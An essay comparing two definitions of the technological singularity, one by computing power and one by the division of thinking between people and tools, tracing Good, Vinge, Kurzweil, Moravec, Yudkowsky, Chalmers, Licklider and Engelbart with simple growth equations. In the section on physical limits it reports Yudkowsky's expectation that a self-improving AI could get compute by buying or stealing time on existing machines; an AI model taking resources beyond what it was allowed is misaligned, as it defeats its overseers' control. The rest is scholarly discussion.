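# Defining the technological singularity: computing power or a shift of thinking between people and tools

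## What "singularity" has meant, and the two definitions

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technology changes human affairs so much that earlier experience is no longer a guide. Some writers expect it within decades, others doubt that it will ever come, and in 2026 a few claim that it has begun. They do not all mean the same thing by the word. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) gathers sixteen statements of the idea and leaves the seventeenth for the reader to write. The earliest dates from 1847, when an editor worried that crank-operated calculators might one day lead to machines with ideas beyond human understanding.

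Two definitions of the singularity recur in this literature. The first is based on computing power, with machines coming to calculate so much, so fast or so cheaply that ordinary expectations fail. The second is based on where thinking happens, as people come to share their intellectual work with tools, machines and networks in a new way. The two often go together because cheaper computing makes new tools possible, and few authors hold either one alone. But they are different claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

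### From von Neumann's conversation to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann, Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician, had worked on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled von Neumann's fear that civilization might come to value abstract science less because human interests might change. He then described a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

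That is the whole passage. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, does not make clear which speaker chose the word, and mentions neither computers nor machine intelligence. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to whom he sent a first draft, that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline and expected time for corrections, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what was meant. In mathematics, the size of a function grows to infinity near a pole, which is one kind of singularity, but near an essential singularity the function does not approach any value, finite or infinite. If Ulam meant "essential" in this technical sense, which nobody can now establish, he was picturing less a curve that shoots upward than a future that cannot be extrapolated from the past.

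I. J. Good, a British statistician, described a mechanism for the singularity without using the word. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, people could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with the intelligence of the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to progress explosively at that stage.

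Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build its own more capable successors.

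Good's definition guarantees that the machine outdoes people at design, but not that each generation improves on the last by as much as before. If the first machine gains ten units of ability over its makers, its successor five more, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain never passes twenty, however many generations follow. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly design gets harder as the machines get better, which the definition does not specify. The definition also does not include any quantity of computing. In lines collected on the website organism.earth, Good expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a great many things in parallel. These were requirements for building the machine, not part of his definition of it.

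Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" to the idea of minds that create greater minds. He used the word in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, comparing the coming change to the centre of a black hole (the passage is reprinted by Danaylov). Vinge (1993) developed the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected these superhuman minds to drive progress and probably to create still greater minds even faster. People would then have to discard their models of the future.

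Vinge listed four routes to the singularity. Researchers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, which is the route most people imagine. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between computers and people may become so intimate that one can reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent. Biologists may also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Only the first route produces an autonomous machine. In the network and interface routes, people are part of whatever becomes superhuman, and Vinge included both from the beginning of his essay.

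He called these mixed routes intelligence amplification, which means using better tools, methods or interfaces to increase people's intellectual abilities. He thought this was very likely the easier approach, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, decision software that users can guide as well as consult, and group software that makes a team more effective than its members. The Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest of all the projects on his list, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would fail because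 of their complexity if system administrators didn't have help from its "group mind".

Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and expected that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He gave little weight to speed alone. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Strong superhumanity would take a different sort of mind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like.

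Vinge nonetheless based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that every route except the biological one depends in large part on better hardware. A later reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, includes comments he added in 2003. In them he wrote that the biological route also depends on hardware, indirectly. He had come to think the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might build machines with enough raw power but never manage to organize the parts. On rereading Good's paper, he found that Good had also considered a mixed route. Good had speculated that a symbiosis of people and machines might be an interim step to the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed chess teams of humans and computers.

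### What it is, what causes it and what tracks it

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effect, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition is about the pace of change and includes no figure for computing power. Kurzweil gives one in a Q&A about his ideas, where he puts the singularity in 2045 and says that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

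The definition of the singularity is separate from its cause and from any indicator (a measurable quantity) of how near it is. Quoting the billion as the definition confuses the three. A fever, for example, can indicate an infection, but it is neither the infection nor the virus causing it. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a pace of change that unenhanced human intelligence cannot follow. Its cause is machine intelligence that can access its own design and improve it in ever quicker cycles, and the indicator is computing power. Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which any of the routes he describes could cause. His indicators include hardware progress, the automation of increasingly high-level jobs, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever sooner.

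*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, objects to the billion figure. If the singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when hardware reaches that level, or why the developments Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. The analysis concedes that the figure could at least mark a latest date, since some disruption ought to come before hardware gets that far. The objection is serious if the figure is meant to define the singularity, but less so if it is an indicator, which only has to move along with the thing it indicates. Kurzweil would still have to explain why the two move together, which his argument from accelerating returns is meant to do.

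Kurzweil's position is mixed on whether the merging of people and machines is the singularity. In the same questions and answers, he describes an intimate merger between the human species and its technology, but says this is "just the precursor" to the singularity. Yet *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) moves directly from the pace of change to the prospect of combining human brain power with that of computers. The publisher's description of a later Kurzweil book uses "singularity" for a future in which, by 2045, people connect their brains directly with AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

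Other definitions are based on what happens to intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorts views of the singularity into three schools, described in an entry on the forum LessWrong: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon past which nobody can predict minds smarter than their own (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). According to the same entry, an intelligence explosion might also happen through people with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains, not only through computers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "technological singularity" for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This fits neither of the two definitions, because it is based on machine capability rather than on an amount of computing or a division of labour with people.

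### The two definitions

Computing power is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second measures speed, and total FLOP measures the work done. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a thousand seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOP of work. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* compares a mobile phone with the computer Kurzweil shared as an undergraduate. The phone is a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, which multiplies to a billionfold gain in price-performance.

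Some authors express computing power in brain equivalents, or multiples of what one human brain is estimated to compute. These estimates vary enormously. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion, at least ten million times the first group's figure.

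Under the computing-power definition, the singularity arrives when the amount, speed or price of computation passes some level or grows without limit. The first condition requires someone to choose a level and defend it. Growth without limit picks out a date only if it is faster than exponential. A quantity that follows C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/T) doubles every T years but is finite on every date. If a quantity follows C(t) = K / (t* − t) instead, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 16 years, the next takes 8, then 4, then 2, and the formula reaches infinity after 32 years, at the date t*. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real computer performs infinitely many operations, so t* can at most mark a date by which the formula no longer describes the world.

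The rival definition draws on distributed cognition, the study of thinking as a process spread over people, instruments, records and time. When someone does long division on paper, for example, the intermediate figures stay on the page, so the calculation is spread across the person and the paper. One can accept this description without accepting the extended mind thesis, a stronger philosophical claim that some external things are literally part of a person's mind.

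The distributed-cognition definition is that the singularity is a large change in the division of thinking between people and the things outside them. Applying it requires saying who or what remembers, calculates, proposes, checks and decides, before and after the change. J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis* distinguishes tools that extend a person from automated systems in which the people who remain "are there more to help than to be helped" and mostly do what engineers found infeasible to automate. A large enough shift toward either would count. "Large" is vague, so this definition needs a threshold as much as one based on FLOP does. Vinge's discussion of networks and interfaces comes close to this definition, but he would call a new division of thinking a singularity only if something superhuman came out of it.

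### Four imagined worlds

Suppose that over some period computing power either grows a hundredfold or stays flat, and that the division of thinking between people and tools either changes greatly or does not. Suppose also that hundredfold growth is enough to pass whatever level is required by the computing-power definition. This last assumption is generous, because computing power has grown a billionfold since Kurzweil's student days, equal to four and a half hundredfold gains in a row, and he still places the singularity in the future.

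| Computing | Division of thinking | On the computing-power definition | On the distributed-cognition definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows a hundredfold | Changes greatly | Singularity | Singularity |
| Grows a hundredfold | Stays as it was | Singularity | No singularity |
| Stays flat | Changes greatly | No singularity | Singularity |
| Stays flat | Stays as it was | No singularity | No singularity |

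If computing power and the division of thinking between people and tools both change, scientists might hand much of the work of framing questions and checking answers to machines running on hardware a hundred times as powerful. Both definitions classify this case the same way, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

If computing power grew but human thinking did not change, the extra operations would go into sharper films, finer weather grids and longer simulations, while doctors, judges and engineers would reason through the same steps as before. In 1993 Vinge described something close to this as a future without a singularity, with very powerful hardware and splendid signal processing but nothing that ever wakes up. It would still count as a singularity under the computing-power definition. A defender of that definition might reply that so much computing would have to change human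 thinking. That may be true, but it is a claim about what computing causes, and it makes the change in thinking what matters.

In the reverse case, chip makers stop improving their products, and people reorganize their work around the machines they already have. Staff in clinics, schools and laboratories leave to software the remembering and proposing they used to do, and turn to setting goals and judging results. This is a singularity only under the distributed-cognition definition. But better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so anyone who counts useful results instead of physical FLOP may deny that computing stood still. Anyone using the computing-power definition has to specify which of the two they are counting.

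What Vinge calls the singularity could happen without any change in computing power or in how thinking is divided between people and tools. Biologists might find a way to raise human intelligence far above its present range. People would then think much better with the same tools, while still doing the same share of the thinking in their own heads. Neither definition would count this as a singularity.

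## Arguments for defining it by computing power

A definition based on computing power refers to something that people can measure. Nobody has an agreed unit for superhuman intelligence, or for a change in the division of thinking between people and tools, but engineers can count the operations a machine performs in a second. That doesn't make computing the right thing to measure. Defenders of the definition also have to show that enough computing brings the other changes with it. Their argument has four steps, although no single author puts it in quite this form:

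1. The brain computes, so a machine that did the same processing could do the same thinking.
2. The brain's capacity is finite, and researchers can estimate it in operations per second.
3. Computers keep improving and will pass that capacity.
4. Machines that match human researchers will then design computers, and each faster machine will shorten the design of the next.

If all four hold, computing power both causes the singularity and sets its date. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ enormously, but steady doubling limits how far an error moves the date. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. A ten-millionfold error, as large as the disagreement at the 1992 workshop, moves it by about 23 years.

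The claim that the brain computes is more controversial. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends the weaker claim that the brain is a machine made of law-governed parts, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes, since an AI does not have to be a computer in the ordinary sense. This reply defends the possibility of AI but not the computing-power definition, because if Penrose is right, FLOP do not measure what the brain does.

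### When growth reaches infinity

Let C stand for computing power, in multiples of some starting amount, and dC/dt for the rate at which it grows. In the simplest case, growth is proportional to the amount already there:

dC/dt = kC

With k = 0.35 a year, this is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling about every two years.

Now suppose that better computers also speed up the work of improving computers. A small extra exponent, a, expresses this:

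dC/dt = kC^(1+a)

Dividing both sides by C^(1+a) and integrating gives

1/C^a = 1/C₀^a − akt

where C₀ is the starting amount. If a is above 0, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(a k C₀^a)

C goes to infinity as 1/C^a falls to zero, so t* is the date of a finite-time singularity. With C₀ = 1 and k = 0.35, a = 1 gives t* = 1/0.35, or about 2.9 years, and a = 0.1 gives t* = 1/0.035, or about 29 years. When a = 0, the equation is the ordinary exponential again, and C never becomes infinite in finite time. If a is negative, so that improvements get harder to find as computers get better, growth is slower than exponential.

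| Years from the start | a = −0.1 | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 33 | 74 | infinity already passed |
| 20 | 200 | 1,100 | 170,000 | infinity already passed |
| 28 | 930 | 18,000 | about 10¹⁷ | infinity already passed |

After two years, nobody could tell the first three columns apart with real data, but only one of them ever reaches infinity, in the twenty-ninth year. Predicting a finite-time singularity from a growth curve therefore requires knowing the exponent very precisely, or having an independent reason to think it is above 1.

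The computer scientist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent in his growth equation as (n+1)/n and found that, in suitable units, the solution reaches infinity at time n. A larger n brings the exponent closer to 1 and delays the singularity, but any finite n still produces one.

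### The versions of Yudkowsky, Moravec and Kurzweil

The simplest argument for an exponent above 1 comes from *Staring Into The Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky announced in November 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once machines equal human researchers, they do that work themselves. Two years later their speed has doubled, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, the next into six months, and so on. The total is

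2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as they did at the start, and 1.4 days remain. After twenty, they run a million times as fast, and two minutes remain.

Yudkowsky's series is the equation with a = 1. The equation gives 2.9 years instead of four because the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately, rather than waiting for each doubling to finish as they do in the series.

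Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the passage where Yudkowsky calculates a date of 2021 from the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. Chalmers takes this as the date of the singularity itself. If it is only the date when machines match the brain's processing power, computing power was due to become infinite in 2025. Chalmers adds that Yudkowsky's web page is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends.

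In a mailing-list exchange, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that greater intelligence wasn't necessary, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. This answer is the purest form of the computing-power view, since it requires machines only to become faster.

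But Hanson's point applies to designing chips as much as to designing minds. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes 50 percent more work than the one before. The next doublings then take 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the times still add up to a finite total of eight years. If each doubling instead takes twice as much work as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. Yudkowsky assumed that the amount of work per doubling stays constant, which is the assumption Hanson had questioned.

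In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) explains more fully why research by computers might change the curve. He uses V for the speed and memory of computers and W for the world's knowledge. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. One discovery might put twice as many gates on a chip, and another might get twice the computation out of each gate, so together they quadruple the chip's computing power. This gives V = exp(W).

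When a constant number of people do the research unaided, W grows at a steady rate and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do all the research, W grows in proportion to V. The growth of V is then proportional to V², the case a = 1 again, and V reaches infinity on a definite date. Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. In that case, the growth of V looks like Moore's law for a long time, and then V also goes to infinity.

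Moravec called his assumption about V "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and because searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If V equals W, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If computers become both more powerful and more numerous in line with knowledge, so that V = W², there is a singularity again. In messages from 1999, Hal Finney, another participant in the mailing-list discussions, objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more people and machines would cause losses. A reply in the same thread made the more basic objection that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Both objections concern the assumptions rather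 than the mathematics, which is sound. Moravec gives no measurements to show which of his equations describes actual research.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is mathematically more modest. Under this law, biological and technological evolution speed up because they use the products of each stage to create the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil (2005) derives the law for computing in two steps. First, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which gives exponential growth. He then adds that people also spend exponentially more on computing, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially and growth is double exponential. In his data, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the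 time he was writing.

Kurzweil's law predicts double exponential growth, which is extremely fast but never reaches infinity. In the same appendix, he shows that a slightly different equation would give a true singularity. He rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thinks the double exponential fits the trends. He then derives the double exponential a second way, from the value of networks, with the equation dW/dt = W + W ln W. Moravec tried the same equation in 2003 and also found no singularity, but he got one when he squared the logarithm.

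Kurzweil took 10¹⁶ calculations per second as the capacity of one human brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. The curve of computing power per dollar is smooth in both years, so the dates come from the levels he chose.

### Speed without intelligence, and intelligence without speed

Chalmers calls the process in Yudkowsky's series a speed explosion, and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the argument for it in 1985. He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. The same mediocre program might run ever faster, or each new program might be more intelligent than the last but run no faster. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, whether or not speed also increases, so he does not hold the computing-power definition.

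His own argument uses three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds only if intelligent beings are not prevented from using their abilities, for example by a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

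Chalmers bases his argument that AI will arrive mainly on brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave as the brain does. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Computing power matters a good deal to both arguments, because simulating brains and evolving programs use a lot of computing in place of a theory of intelligence.

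Computing power is useful for moving from AI to AI+, but it is not enough. Chalmers argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, where a better learning algorithm gives a more intelligent system. He points out that brain emulation is not obviously such a method, because emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Faster computers would run an emulation faster, and more computers would run more emulations, but the gain in intelligence would have to come from some other method. Emulated researchers might find that method sooner than people would.

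Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis is false if gains shrink from one generation to the next, as in the earlier example of ten units, then five, then two and a half. Chalmers thinks larger gains are more plausible, and compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing also differed from most people in his training and interests.

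Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, reports a parody that tests the proportionality thesis. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested replacing Good's machine with a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher and can therefore train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that hardly anyone expects. Chalmers thinks that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the limits of the human brain may reduce the gains further. Machine design may be different, but defenders of the thesis have to explain why. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his article concentrated on the thesis, since he thinks the success of his argument may depend on it.

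The effect of speed is clearest when the speed and intelligence explosions happen together. Chalmers imagines machines that need two years of their own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Multiplying intelligence by a hundred takes 49 such generations, which would last 98 years at a constant speed but just under four if the speed doubles each time. However, all the gain in intelligence comes from the 10 percent improvements. Without them, the same four years would produce machines that were much faster but no more intelligent than the first.

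Vinge thought very fast machines would not be enough for a singularity, and gave the example of a dog with a thousand years to think. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks such a being would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even without better algorithms. The two examples are consistent because the physicists could build the bomb given enough time, so running them 160 million times faster would produce one in a second, while no amount of time would let the dog build one. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so more computing makes a large difference only after someone has found software capable of the work.

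### Software as the limit

Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought software was the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Solomonoff (1985) was also more confident about hardware than about theory. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he predicted that by 2005 the hardware for one of his later milestones would cost about $100,000, but he allowed anything from one to fifty years for a general theory of problem solving.

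In 1988, Moravec expected enough computing power for human-level AI in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 machine by 2030. Finney (1999) found it funny that he was by then predicting human-level machines by 2040, which can look like moving the goal. But the earlier dates were for computing power and the later one was for intelligence, so both predictions could be right if finding the software took another ten years or more. The computing-power definition doesn't account for that delay.

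The best reply is that machines can improve software too. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) replaced his series of doublings with a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. Each of these lets it think more, and how much more determines what happens next.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. If each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb the average might be 2.3. Yudkowsky uses these three cases to sort opinions about AI, though he does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

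In the case below one, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. A machine that spends a million units of work on itself gets back about 14, and reinvesting those 14 raises the next return by about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In the case slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.

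If the returns are far above one, a single system improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains the way a machine could. He calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection may face different difficulties from an engineer. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

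A series of posts by CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, uses chess to argue that better hardware and algorithms bring low returns. For more than thirty years, the computing power behind chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like this, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then intelligence after T years is only roughly proportional to T log T.

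But the straight line depends on the scale. A player who is 100 Elo points stronger should win 64 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Another 100 points multiply the odds by 1.8 again, so a straight line in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers noticed the same problem with his own argument, which works on some measures of intelligence and almost certainly fails on others, such as logarithmic ones. Neither Elo points nor the odds of winning measure how long a better machine takes to design the next one, which is the number that matters here.

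In his later account, Yudkowsky answers the software objection better than in his series, but he gives up much of the computing-power definition. He treats computing as one investment among several. A machine could improve its algorithms enormously on the same hardware, or hardly improve with a million times more hardware.

### Physical limits

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* explains why computing, like other physical growth, cannot grow exponentially forever under known physics. A given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information. If people expand into space to get more room, they cannot travel faster than light, so the volume they can use grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond the next fifteen years, well before absolute limits apply.

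Leitl (1996) expected the limits much sooner. Answering Yudkowsky's claim that computer power doubles every two years, he wrote that computing was already in its "saturation zone". He argued that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that progress would come in jumps. His forecast of the end of growth was far too early, but his argument is a fair warning against treating one measure of chip performance as the growth of computing in general.

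Limits rule out an infinite value, but Chalmers replies that these limits may be so far above the human brain that they don't matter in practice. His example supports this. If its machines could never run more than about a thousand times faster than the first human-level ones, the first ten generations would still take just under four years. The remaining 39 would take about 17 hours each, so the hundredfold gain in intelligence would arrive only a month later than without the limit.

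Delays are a more serious problem than limits. These calculations assume that each generation takes only as long as the thinking, but someone also has to manufacture the chips, and a factory does not work faster because its designers think faster. If each generation needs three months of manufacturing, the times no longer add up to a finite total. After ten generations, the machines design a new chip in less than a day, but making it still takes three months. Computing power then doubles about every three months, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

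Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much a delay can matter. The reaction in Fermi's pile took as long as two minutes to double because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appear late. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average of 1.0006 new fissions per fission, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid waiting for new hardware at first by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing machines, and to build new hardware later. This is a good reply for software, but the sudden change would again come from something other than growth in the world's computing power.

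### Finding a date on a smooth curve

Exponential growth has no special date, because the curve has the same shape wherever it starts. If computing power doubles every two years, it is always 32 times what it was a decade before. Princeton CITP argues that savings at 1 percent interest also grow exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich, and that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing over several decades has not fundamentally changed human existence.

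One reply is to name a level of computing power, as Kurzweil does with the capacity of one human brain or of all human brains. This gives a date, but if the software is not ready, nothing in particular has to happen on that date.

Moravec's equations allow a less arbitrary choice of date. In his mixed case, where people and computers both do research, the computers' contribution eventually equals the people's. Computing power then becomes infinite after exactly the time it took to double when people worked alone. If that was two years, the curve stops resembling Moore's law around the moment of equality and reaches infinity two years later. Physical limits and delays would make the exact figure wrong, but the change from research at a human pace to research at a machine's pace would still be a real turning point. It is the best date for a definition based on computing power, but it depends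 on how much of the research machines do compared with people, and the amount of computing needed to reach it depends on what the software can do.

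## Arguments for defining it by how thinking is distributed

In Moravec's equations, the turning point comes when computers contribute as much to research as people do, so it already depends on how people and machines divide intellectual work. Defenders of the distributed-cognition definition focus on this division, and treat computing power as one of several things that can change it. They argue that what people can work out depends on the whole arrangement of people, tools and methods. A large enough shift in that arrangement could therefore change human affairs so much that earlier experience no longer applied, even if computers got no faster.

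### Licklider's week-long calculation

In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to track what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems because the clerical work was feasible. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he admits that one person observing himself is an inadequate sample.

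If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider could have done 1/0.15, or nearly seven, times as much thinking in the same hours. A faster machine could not improve on that, because the remaining 15 percent of the time went to his own thinking. But he could also have taken on problems he had avoided because of the clerical work, a gain the sevenfold figure does not include.

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree, for example, depends on a particular insect for pollination, and the insect's larvae depend on the fig for food and a place to live. In the partnership he expected, people would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and deal with very unlikely situations. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. They might also suggest a course of action, but in a secondary role. He hoped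 the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

For this to happen, people had to be able to use computers while still working out what the problem was. Licklider imagines a commander directing a battle with a computer of his day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer, which comes out as 20 feet of paper covered with numbers, but by then the battle is over. An infinitely fast computer would have saved less than six minutes. Almost all the delay comes from the way people and the machine work together, which is the simplest argument for looking at that arrangement instead of computing power.

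Computing power still matters in this example. Licklider thought that the computers of 1960 were too fast and too expensive to wait for one person to think, and that many users would have to share each machine. Cheaper computing later removed that obstacle by making a different arrangement affordable, so this definition treats it as a cause of the change rather than the change itself.

### Engelbart's loop

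Douglas Engelbart worked on the same problem at Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treats a person and their language, artifacts, methodology and training as one system. Someone who does long division on paper uses all four. The pencil and paper are artifacts, the numerals belong to a language, the sequence of steps is a method, and school provided the training. Engelbart was willing to call his aim intelligence amplification, but he did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system.

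He illustrates this with an imaginary typewriter. A writer passes a stylus over lines of an old draft, and the machine types them into a new one. This speeds up the minor task of copying. But once rearranging a draft takes little effort, the writer can put thoughts down in any order, sort them afterwards and follow more complicated lines of argument. A small change to a low-level task can reorganize work several levels above it, so the amount of computing in a tool is a poor guide to how much the tool changes the work.

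Engelbart and his colleagues also tried making a tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and their hands and arms soon tired. Engelbart then asked how commerce, government and reasoned argument would have developed if nobody had ever had a better pencil. The experiment is crude, but making a tool worse, or taking it away, is a useful way to learn what it contributes, because we can then see what people can no longer do.

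Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. Two of his nine reasons were that it is easy to test whether a program works and that his researchers could use any improvement in their own programming. He proposed that a group of four to six people build tools for their own work and then use those tools to build better ones. The research was meant to help people who deal with complex intellectual problems, including the researchers themselves. Engelbart called this the regenerative feature of the plan and thought the research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

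Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the same structure as Engelbart's. Making tools for thinking takes thinking, as designing machines does, so people with better tools for thinking can make better tools. But Good's machines do the designing themselves, while Engelbart's loop includes people in every round, and they need time to learn the new tools and judge whether they help.

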